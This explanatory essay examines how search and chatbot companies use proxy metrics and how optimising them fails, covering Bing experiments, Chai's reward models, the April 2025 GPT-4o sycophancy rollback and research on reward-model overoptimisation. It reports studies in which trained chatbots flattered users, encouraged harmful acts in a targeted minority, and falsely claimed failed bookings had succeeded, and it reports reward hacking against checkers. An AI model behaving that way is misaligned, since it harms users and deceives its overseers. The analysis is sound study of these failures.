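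Someone with an idea for a metric can then calculate it for every experiment in the collection. This involves a lot of data. For 100 two-week tests, Bing would have to read about four years' worth of search logs, so it stored the relevant parts separately and cut the running time from about 100 hours to five. The main score is *label agreement*:

label agreement = experiments in which the metric moved significantly in the right direction / all labelled experiments

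For each metric, Dmitriev and Wu treated whichever direction agreed with more of the labels as the good one. For queries per user, queries per session and the click rate on ads, that direction was a fall. This supports the lesson of the ranking bug with evidence from a collection of experiments rather than one accident.

Sessions per user had the lowest agreement of the metrics they compared. But the score combines directionality with sensitivity, so a low score doesn't mean that the metric was often wrong. The invented figures below show how the two can come apart:

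| | Right | Wrong | No significant change | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric that rarely moves | 4 | 0 | 96 | 4% |
| Metric that often moves | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45% |

The metric with the higher score is wrong in a quarter of the cases where it gives an answer. Dmitriev and Wu tried versions of the formula that penalised wrong answers, but mostly used the simple one. They argued that disagreements usually have a known cause and that the analyst will see warning signs in other metrics. This is reasonable if somebody checks those signs, but risky if the company gives teams a target for one metric, because they could then pursue changes that it wrongly scores as improvements.

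Of the simple metrics, the click rate on web results did best, although Dmitriev and Wu say that Bing's own success metrics, whose definitions are secret, did better. In the collection, replacing time to click with time to long click tripled label agreement and almost doubled sensitivity, without adding errors. The two metrics moved significantly in opposite directions twice, and time to long click was correct both times. Changing the long-click threshold from 30 seconds to 15 or 60 made little difference.

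Labelled experiments are a limited test of a metric because the panel chose them for being interesting. Dmitriev and Wu therefore advise also trying each promising metric on a random sample of experiments. A metric that worked on a page of ten links may also fail on AI summaries, which nobody had tested when the panel chose its experiments.

A company can check a metric without asking a panel which version of the product is better, by deliberately making the product worse and seeing whether the metric responds. In Bing's test of worse rankings, the success rate reacted much sooner than sessions per user, so a company that wants a quick warning would choose the success rate. But this test shows only that the success rate responds to bad ranking. To find out whether it also responds to irrelevant ads or false summaries, the company would have to expose users to those too.

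Later work has not removed the need for a trusted reference. In 2026, Hwang and colleagues checked their new measure of success against both human judges and sessions per user. If long-term reversals are as rare as the experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues thought, a short-term proxy will usually be safe, but a company will have few past reversals for testing whether its proxy would detect another.

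### Guardrails in use

Even a good metric can miss harm in another part of the product, so companies combine it with guardrail metrics. At Microsoft, according to Dmitriev and colleagues, most teams calculate hundreds of metrics for each experiment but use only a handful to decide on a launch. They first check that the data are sound, then see whether the main metrics improved and whether any guardrail got much worse. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Baweja and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar arrangement for recommender systems, in which teams use a single "North Star" metric to pick the winner and most of the others to help explain the result.

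The time a page takes to load is a typical guardrail. Almost any new feature slows the page a little, so Microsoft accepts small delays but generally not large ones. A company therefore has to decide how much harm it will tolerate, and whether its test is large enough to rule out more than that. Suppose it will accept a loss of up to 0.5% in sessions per user:

| Measured change | 95% confidence interval | Sensible decision |
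|---|---|---|
| −0.1% | −0.3% to +0.1% | Launch, if the main metric improved |
| −0.1% | −5.1% to +4.9% | Run a larger test |
| −0.8% | −1.0% to −0.6% | Don't launch |

A rule that blocked only statistically significant harm would approve the change in the middle row, even though it could have reduced sessions by 5%. One MSN experiment had a similarly wide confidence interval. Page views per user rose by 0.5%, which would matter to a business of that size, but the interval extended about five percentage points either way. The test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore recommend calculating in advance how many users are needed for both the guardrails and the main metrics.

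Each added guardrail raises the chance of a false alarm. If a harmless change has a 2.5% chance of appearing to damage each of 20 independent guardrails, it has a 40% chance of appearing to damage at least one. Chance can also make a main metric appear to improve. In one Bing experiment, a key measure of satisfaction improved significantly; a difference that large would occur only 2.9% of the time if the change had no effect. Bing repeated the test with twice as many users and found no significant change. It always repeats experiments that seem to improve its key metrics.

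A guardrail can also hold on average but fail on the pages that matter most. Bing once tested a new ad auction that was supposed to raise revenue without showing more ads. Revenue rose by 2.3%, and the number of ads per page fell by 0.6% overall. The fall came from pages that people reloaded by pressing the back button, where the number of ads dropped by 2.3%. On the original results pages, it rose by 0.3%. Bing gave the original pages more weight and concluded that the test had missed its goal.

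### YouTube's changes of metric

YouTube has replaced its main metric more than once. Its recommendations used to favour videos that people were likely to click, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, so videos that many people clicked but closed after ten seconds did much worse.

Watch time is also an imperfect metric, because a longer video isn't necessarily a better one. If someone wants to learn how to lace their shoes, a 40-second demonstration may be all they need, but a ten-minute video that saves the demonstration for the end will keep them watching longer. People also sometimes regret spending an hour on videos.

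YouTube therefore began surveying viewers. In a 2021 blog post, Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote that the company asks people to rate videos from one to five stars and counts their watch time as "valued" only if they give a video four or five. Most people don't answer the surveys, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it had to predict how everyone else would rate videos.

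This should help with videos that people regret watching. But the model's predictions may be wrong for people who never answer surveys, and creators can now do well by making videos with high predicted ratings. Viewers can also give five stars to an inaccurate video, especially if it tells them what they already believe.

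## Chatbots trained or selected on user feedback

A chatbot company controls the answers its product gives, whereas YouTube can promote the videos viewers like but relies on other people to make them. The chatbot company can use feedback from users in two ways. It can compare several versions of its chatbot in an A/B test and launch the one with the best results, just as a search engine chooses between rankings. It can also train a model on the feedback, repeatedly adjusting it to produce more of the answers that people rate highly.

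Training a chatbot on user feedback and using feedback to choose between versions can both reward the wrong thing, but training tries out far more possibilities. An A/B test of five versions can select a flattering chatbot only if one of the five flatters users. During training, the model writes a huge number of answers and gets a score for each. If users give slightly more thumbs-up to answers that begin with a compliment, training will tend to make compliments more common, even if nobody at the company thought of adding them.

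### Chai's longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional people. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used feedback to keep people talking. The company trained a *reward model* on the feedback, rather than the chatbot itself. This second model predicts how users will react to a reply. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

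The feedback cost almost nothing to collect because Chai's logs recorded whether users carried on after each reply and whether they pressed a button to get a different one. A reward model trained on 12 million records of whether people carried on made the average conversation 51% longer, though the paper's abstract claims gains of up to 70%. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four added about another 14%, but the paper has an "X" where the margin of error should be.

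Chai also ran a 30-day test on new users, comparing three reward models with no reward model. The test measured retention, the share of people who use the app on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
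| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users normally remained after 30 days, a 30.3% increase would raise that share to about 13%. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 percentage points.

A company that judged the three models by conversation length would have chosen the one that did least for retention. As with queries per session, people may send more messages because they haven't yet got what they wanted. Retention was Chai's commercial goal, and by that standard the experiment succeeded. But Irvine and colleagues didn't check whether the app was good for its users. They assumed that people who came back were enjoying themselves, which is more reasonable to assume for entertainment than for advice.

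### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, went a step further and trained the chatbot itself on ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users. The training repeated four steps:

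1. The chatbot talks to many simulated users.
2. Each user's reaction becomes a rating.
3. The researchers keep the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, as if users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. They adjust the chatbot to make replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.

They did this in four settings, in which the simulated users rewarded the wrong behaviour:

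| Setting | What brought good ratings | What the trained chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | Encouraged violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Claimed it had succeeded, or talked the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tries it and has a good time | Left out the drawbacks |
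| Political questions | Agreement | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

Most people seeking help with a drug problem presumably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The trained chatbot encouraged most of these users to do harmful things and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice. The susceptible users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to recognise. The researchers got similar results without these hints.

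A simple calculation shows why training would lead to this. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 users want sensible advice and 20 want encouragement. These figures are invented:

| How the chatbot answers | Thumbs-up from the 980 | Thumbs-up from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 196 | 18 | 214 |
| Encouragement only for the 20 | 784 | 18 | 802 |

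Treating the 20 users differently gives the highest total. It would also win an A/B test, where a gain of 1.5% would look like any other modest improvement. An average over all 1,000 users would hide the harm to the 20.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behaviour remained even when these made up 75% of the data. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking experiment, though, this filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but made it more likely to talk people out of travelling, which is harder to notice.

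Standard tests also missed the problem. Sycophancy and toxicity scores often barely changed after the training, and in the 2% experiment they were no different from the original model's. Adding the safety examples improved some of these scores without making the therapy conversations much safer, so a company could easily have concluded from the scores that the examples had worked.

The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward bad answers. The results therefore show what training can do with bad feedback, but not how much bad feedback real people give. Williams and colleagues answer that even a small share is enough. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's judgments made a model better at convincing them that wrong answers were right. Five months after the paper by Williams and colleagues appeared,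 OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of real users, ran into a similar problem.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

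OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. It adjusts the model to make answers with high combined scores more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

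The company published no formula, but a simplified one shows how an extra signal can do this:

reward = main score + w × chance of a thumbs-up

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer has a main score of 0.8 and a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer has a main score of 0.6 and a 90% chance. The total score is the main score plus the chance of a thumbs-up multiplied by a weight w. If w is 0.25, the candid answer totals 0.925 and the flattering one 0.825. If w is 1, the candid answer totals 1.3 and the flattering one 1.5. The flattering answer has the higher total whenever w is above 0.5, even though its main score is lower.

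Before launching the new model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which measure skills such as maths, coding and general chat on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

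The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons between answers, and patterns of use. If training on ratings had made the model more flattering, it would do well in a test that used the same kind of ratings. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight.

The launch began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version of ChatGPT praised poor ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, and it finished about 24 hours later.

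We can't be sure how much of this the new reward caused. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. Still, both of its accounts mention user feedback, even though the company had the evidence to blame something else and good reason to avoid embarrassment.

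### Daily return in the launch decision

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account of the A/B test. The two New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. OpenAI had narrowed many versions of the update down to a handful. Four employees said that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

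The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and flattered people too much. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched HH anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later examined what had gone into HH and found that it had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

In search, return visits were supposed to be the safer metric, and Bing tracked them as sessions per user. That metric had been slow to respond to worse rankings. A similar measure at OpenAI produced a result during a short test, which is normally an advantage, but it wrongly favoured the chatbot version that the company withdrew days later.

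Many users complained about HH as soon as it launched, which seems to contradict the A/B test. The people who complained may not have been typical, or people may enjoy flattery for a few conversations but tire of it once everybody is joking about it. OpenAI hasn't published the return rates, so it's impossible to tell whether HH would have lost its advantage in a longer test.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it partly because it was better at maths, science and coding.

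### New rules for launches

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In the earlier post, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

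A sycophancy test is a guardrail metric, and it would probably have caught HH. It may miss a model that flatters only a few people, as the standard tests did in the 2% experiment. OpenAI would also need to search real conversations for the people most likely to be affected. In 2025 the company estimated from a sample that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

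Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These reports can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how many involved HH, a version of ChatGPT that was the default for only a few days.

### Experiments on flattering advice

HH was only one model, and its test results are secret. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides better public evidence. It tested eleven leading AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

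The researchers then ran two randomized experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it and read an answer from an AI. In the other, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got answers that took their side, and the rest got answers that didn't. The figures compare the people who got flattering answers with those who got the other kind:

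| Rating by participants | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

In both experiments, people trusted the flattering AI more and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects changed little when the researchers adjusted for personality and attitudes to AI, so they don't seem limited to unusually vulnerable people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. In these experiments, even one flattering conversation also made people less willing to take responsibility.

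This is good evidence that people rate flattering advice more highly, but weaker evidence that they return for it, because the researchers asked people after one session what they intended to do and didn't track them over the following weeks. The anonymous accounts of HH describe actual return visits but include no figures. Together, the two sources make it likely that flattery can increase return visits, at least for a while.

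User feedback is more likely to reward a chatbot's bad advice because the harm comes later. When a search engine sends Anna to the wrong shop, she knows within seconds that it has failed. If a chatbot tells her that she owes her sister no apology, she may feel better that evening and come back the next day. Several months later, her sister might stop calling. Even then, Anna might blame her sister and ask the chatbot for more advice.

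### A colder model and a lost friend

OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model, in August 2025. ChatGPT's growth then slowed, according to The Information. OpenAI's leaders told investors in 2026 that growth had recovered with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, two updates that made the model warmer. This fits the idea that warmth brings people back, but the updates also made the model better at office work, and users had complained that GPT-5 was a smaller improvement than they had expected. A warmer model is also not necessarily more sycophantic, since a friendly chatbot can still tell people they are wrong.

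Some users were strongly attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, they protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o every day. Fortune put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 910 million weekly users, the number would be around 900,000. Either way, these users were a tiny minority, but a metric that counts return visits rewards a chatbot for keeping users this loyal.

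Frequent use can also be a warning sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The MIT Media Lab stresses that this is a correlation. Heavy use may be a result of loneliness rather than a cause of it. Even so, the correlation gives companies a reason not to treat heavy use as proof of benefit.

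Return visits are a less reliable sign of quality for chatbots than for search. They may work fairly well for tasks where people soon find out whether the answer was right, such as fixing a program. For personal advice, a company could ask a random sample of users several weeks later how things turned out. Some would still rate a flattering chatbot too highly, so the company would also need outside judges to read the conversations.

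### What developers say they optimise

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In an August 2025 blog post, it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it watched whether people returned each day, week or month. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the Times that return visits show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Bing used the same reasoning, and HH is the best-known case against it.

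In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo linked to his message included the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Like Google's 2019 query target, this goal can be met by improving the product or in ways that don't help users.

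OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It said that ads would not influence the answers and that it did not optimise for time spent. Neither promise excludes training or selecting models on return visits, and a company that sells ads earns more when people come back more often. Anthropic ruled out ads in its chatbot, Claude, the following month. It argued that ads would create an incentive to increase time spent and return visits, and that the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to contrast itself with OpenAI, and its statement doesn't show what it rewards in training.

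Outsiders have tested how the models behave, which doesn't show what the companies optimise. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at noticing mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Researchers at MIT also found it much safer in simulated crises. It still responded poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots, and those people's daily visits would count towards a target for active users.

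## Why the measures fail: Goodhart's law worked through

Of the proxies that search and chatbot companies use, the query count is the easiest to take apart, because it is the product of two numbers that better results push in opposite directions:

queries = tasks attempted × queries per task

When results improve, people need fewer queries for each task from the first day. They also bring more tasks, but only as they notice the improvement and change their habits. If queries per task fall by a fraction a and tasks rise by a fraction b, the query count goes up only if

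(1 + b)(1 − a) > 1, or b > a / (1 − a)

For small changes, tasks must therefore rise by a larger percentage than queries per task fall. A 10% fall in queries per task requires a rise in tasks of just over 11%.

A worse ranking can raise the number of queries. Suppose a user brings 20 tasks a month and needs 1.5 queries for each, which makes 30 queries. If the ranking gets worse and queries per task rise by 10%, to 1.65, the user makes 33 queries a month. The total returns to 30 only if the user attempts about 18.2 tasks (30 / 1.65), which is about 9.1% fewer.

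How long that takes depends on how many tasks the engine eventually loses. The invented figures below assume that the loss follows the kind of curve Google's researchers fitted to ad clicks, and that about 63% of the loss happens in the first eight weeks.

| Eventual loss of tasks | Monthly queries after 2 weeks | After 13 weeks | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32.6 | 31.7 | 31.4 |
| 12% | 32.1 | 29.8 | 29.0 |
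| 20% | 31.5 | 27.7 | 26.4 |

A two-week test favours the worse ranking in every row. A three-month test favours the better ranking in the lower two rows. No test is long enough for the top row, because the count never drops below 30.

Competition largely decides which row a company is in. Kohavi and colleagues expected Bing's customers to "prefer the competition over time", which would put Bing in one of the lower rows. A company whose users keep the preset engine, or expect the alternatives to be worse, is more likely to be in the top row. Even years of query growth would be poor evidence that such a company's results were improving. Google isn't clearly in this position, since its revenue fell within three months in the 2020 study.

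When Bing deliberately tested worse rankings, queries per session rose by about 1% in the first two weeks, while days of use fell by only a third of one percent. If tasks fell about as much as days of use, the drop was still far too small to cancel the rise in queries per session, so the average user's total query count was still up. For the people who got the worst results, the total fell below its normal level after about a week. So a mild decline in quality may be harder to detect from the query count than a severe one, even in a long test.

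Revenue can mislead for even longer. The Bing bug raised revenue per user by over 30%. If revenue per task then held steady, users would have had to cut their tasks by at least 23% (1 − 1/1.3) to bring revenue per user back to normal.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

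*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone and ends up with some tall people who can't play. Picking the winners of A/B tests has the same problem. Suppose the true effects of a company's changes average zero and vary as much as the measurement errors, and both follow a bell curve. A change that appears to improve a metric by 2% then really improves it by about 1% on average. This can explain why gains shrink or vanish when a company repeats a test. It can't explain the query count's failure, because if noise were the only problem, the change with the highest score would still be the best available choice.

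*Extremal* Goodhart happens when someone pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so its readings no longer predict damage in the same way. Ad load may fit this variant. Slightly more ads were associated with higher satisfaction on a search engine that showed about one ad per page, while six ads per search reduced installs in the Android app store. The comparison is only suggestive because these were different products.

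*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. People who like a search engine bring it more tasks, so satisfaction and queries can rise together. Turning off spelling correction, as in Ben Gomes's draft email, would also raise queries, but not satisfaction. This variant fits the query count best. The search case is worse than Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who changes test scores, because turning off spelling correction makes search worse, while false scores don't in themselves make students less capable.

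Gomes warned about designing changes to make people search again, and also about testing ordinary improvements and keeping those that happen to raise queries. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant of Goodhart's law covers only the first practice, because they reserve it for interventions. The second is selection, which in their scheme produces regressional or extremal effects.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with different goals who exploit the measure. Publishers, for example, write clickbait headlines because they expect search engines and video sites to count clicks. An incentive can have the same effect, as in the story that people in colonial India began breeding cobras because British authorities paid for dead ones. Google's 2019 query target gave its own staff this kind of incentive.

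The allegations against Amazon may not fit any of these variants. A Goodhart effect occurs when pursuing a metric stops serving the optimiser's own goal. If Amazon's executives knowingly accepted lost sales in exchange for ad revenue, as the FTC alleges, their metric was serving their goal, and shoppers lost out because they wanted something different from the company. A more accurate measure of profit would have protected shoppers only if the irrelevant ads were going to cost Amazon more than they earned in the long run.

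### The Bing bug and the definition

The Bing bug wasn't an instance of Goodhart's law as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, because their definition requires optimisation to cause a collapse in the relationship between a goal and the measure used for it. Nobody had worsened the results to raise the query count, so optimisation wasn't the cause. It's also doubtful that the relationship between result quality and query count collapsed. Other things being equal, worse rankings had probably always made people search more in the short run, and the bug made the effect large enough to notice.

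The case for the other answer is that query share was one of Bing's goals, so the measure had already become a target. The target made sense over several years, because a search engine that improves will normally attract more searches. It became a problem when people applied it to experiments lasting a few weeks, in which better results led to fewer searches.

The narrower answer seems better because it separates two problems that need different remedies. The bug showed that query counts, the proxy, moved in the wrong direction when rankings changed. If Bing had then chosen rankings by their query counts, it would have exploited that fault, producing a Goodhart effect in the ordinary sense. Google's emails come closer to the strict definition, because the head of Chrome told his staff to prioritise work that was good for both users and query volume. The GPT-4o update comes closer still, because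 OpenAI trained the model on the ratings that appear to have made its behaviour worse.

### True quality under optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of a proxy that works at first and then fails. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, using 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and checked its answers with the large one.

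In one method, the small reward model picks the best of n answers, much as Chai's did. As n grows, the chosen answers move further from what the language model would normally write. The researchers measured this distance, d, as the square root of a standard statistical quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this method equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true score followed a simple curve:

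true score = d × (α − βd)

Here α determines how fast quality rises at first and β how sharply the curve bends down. The score peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | Distance (d) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

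Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Training the language model by reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall that fit a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the fall. A larger language model started from a higher score but didn't overoptimise more.

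They attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, because simple noise can't cause it. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training examples, a reward model may keep favouring length after the extra words have stopped helping.

The design leaves out mistakes by the human judges. If people rate flattering advice more highly, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will still score flattery higher. Better prediction alone therefore wouldn't have solved OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o.

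The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but the pattern has reappeared with newer ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on medical questions while another model checked its answers against a list of criteria. With a weak checker, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, the score was still rising when training ended.

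Even with the stronger checker, AI judges that used the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, so the criteria themselves were part of the problem.

Collecting more human feedback also improves results only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%. They conclude that a company with little data should keep its model closer to the original.

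### Harm from the first step

These curves rise to a peak before they fall, so a company optimising against an ordinary reward model can benefit if it stops in time. The main difference in search is that picking rankings by query count makes results worse from the first choice, so stopping early only limits the damage.

Some reward models fail in this way too. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, using the reward model's scores to choose from up to 32 answers. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. The other six all involved writing code. In one of these, accuracy clearly rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, with a peak at two. In three others, accuracy fell as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from, and in the worst case the highest-scoring of 32 programs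 was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random pick.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small study of legal reasoning in which accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% early in training, between steps 15 and 45, while the reward rose. By the end of training, the model's answers to a larger set of questions were longer and cited more sources, but were correct far less often than before.

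These failures are less common than one might expect from the general theory. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a rise followed by a fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. But Gui and colleagues' results suggest that the fall often begins only with more answers than people compare in practice, or doesn't happen at all if the errors are well behaved.

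A company can't fix the query count as a metric by aiming for fewer queries instead, because people who leave the search engine make none. Whether more queries are a good sign also depends on what changed. If a search engine adds live train times, people may start using it for a new kind of task, while their other tasks take as many queries as before. Query growth would then be reasonable evidence that the feature was useful. A new ranking mostly changes the number of queries per task, so query growth can mean that the results got worse.

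### If every metric is a proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", whichever measure someone chooses. One could object that if every metric is an imperfect proxy, Goodhart's law counts against sessions per user and human ratings as much as against query counts, and doesn't help anyone choose between them.

The objection is right about the law's familiar wording, but metrics make different kinds of errors, and some are harmless. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge's fixed bias can't make true quality fall while its scores rise. If the judge gives every answer ten extra points, the best answer still ranks first.

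Rare but enormous errors are much more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the law is very weak when errors follow a bell curve, but that optimisation can become harmful when extreme errors are common enough. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is worthless but the reward model gives it a huge score by mistake. The model's average accuracy stays the same however many answers there are, but the highest-scoring answer will be worthless about 0.4% of the time when there are four to choose from, 63% when there are 1,000, and over 99% when there are 5,000.

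A metric's usefulness therefore depends partly on how hard a company pushes it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports this with a formal model in which a sufficiently capable system that maximises an imperfect proxy does terrible harm, while a more limited one can improve on the starting point. The developers of a chatbot described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) had models that predicted whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. They found these models unsuitable for direct training, partly because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments. They still used the predictions as additional scores when ranking candidate answers.

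Goodhart's law affects the search metrics differently. The query count is a bad way to choose rankings even if a company relies on it only lightly. Sessions per user can work as a guardrail but would be riskier as a target. Ratings by trained judges avoid the problem of repeated searches, but Google's rulebook for the judges is public, so publishers can write pages to suit it.

None of this shows in advance how far a company can optimize a metric before true quality starts to fall. The company can look for that point, but Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample can rule out a fall at larger sample sizes. For example, a reward model that works well with 32 answers may still fail with 1,000.
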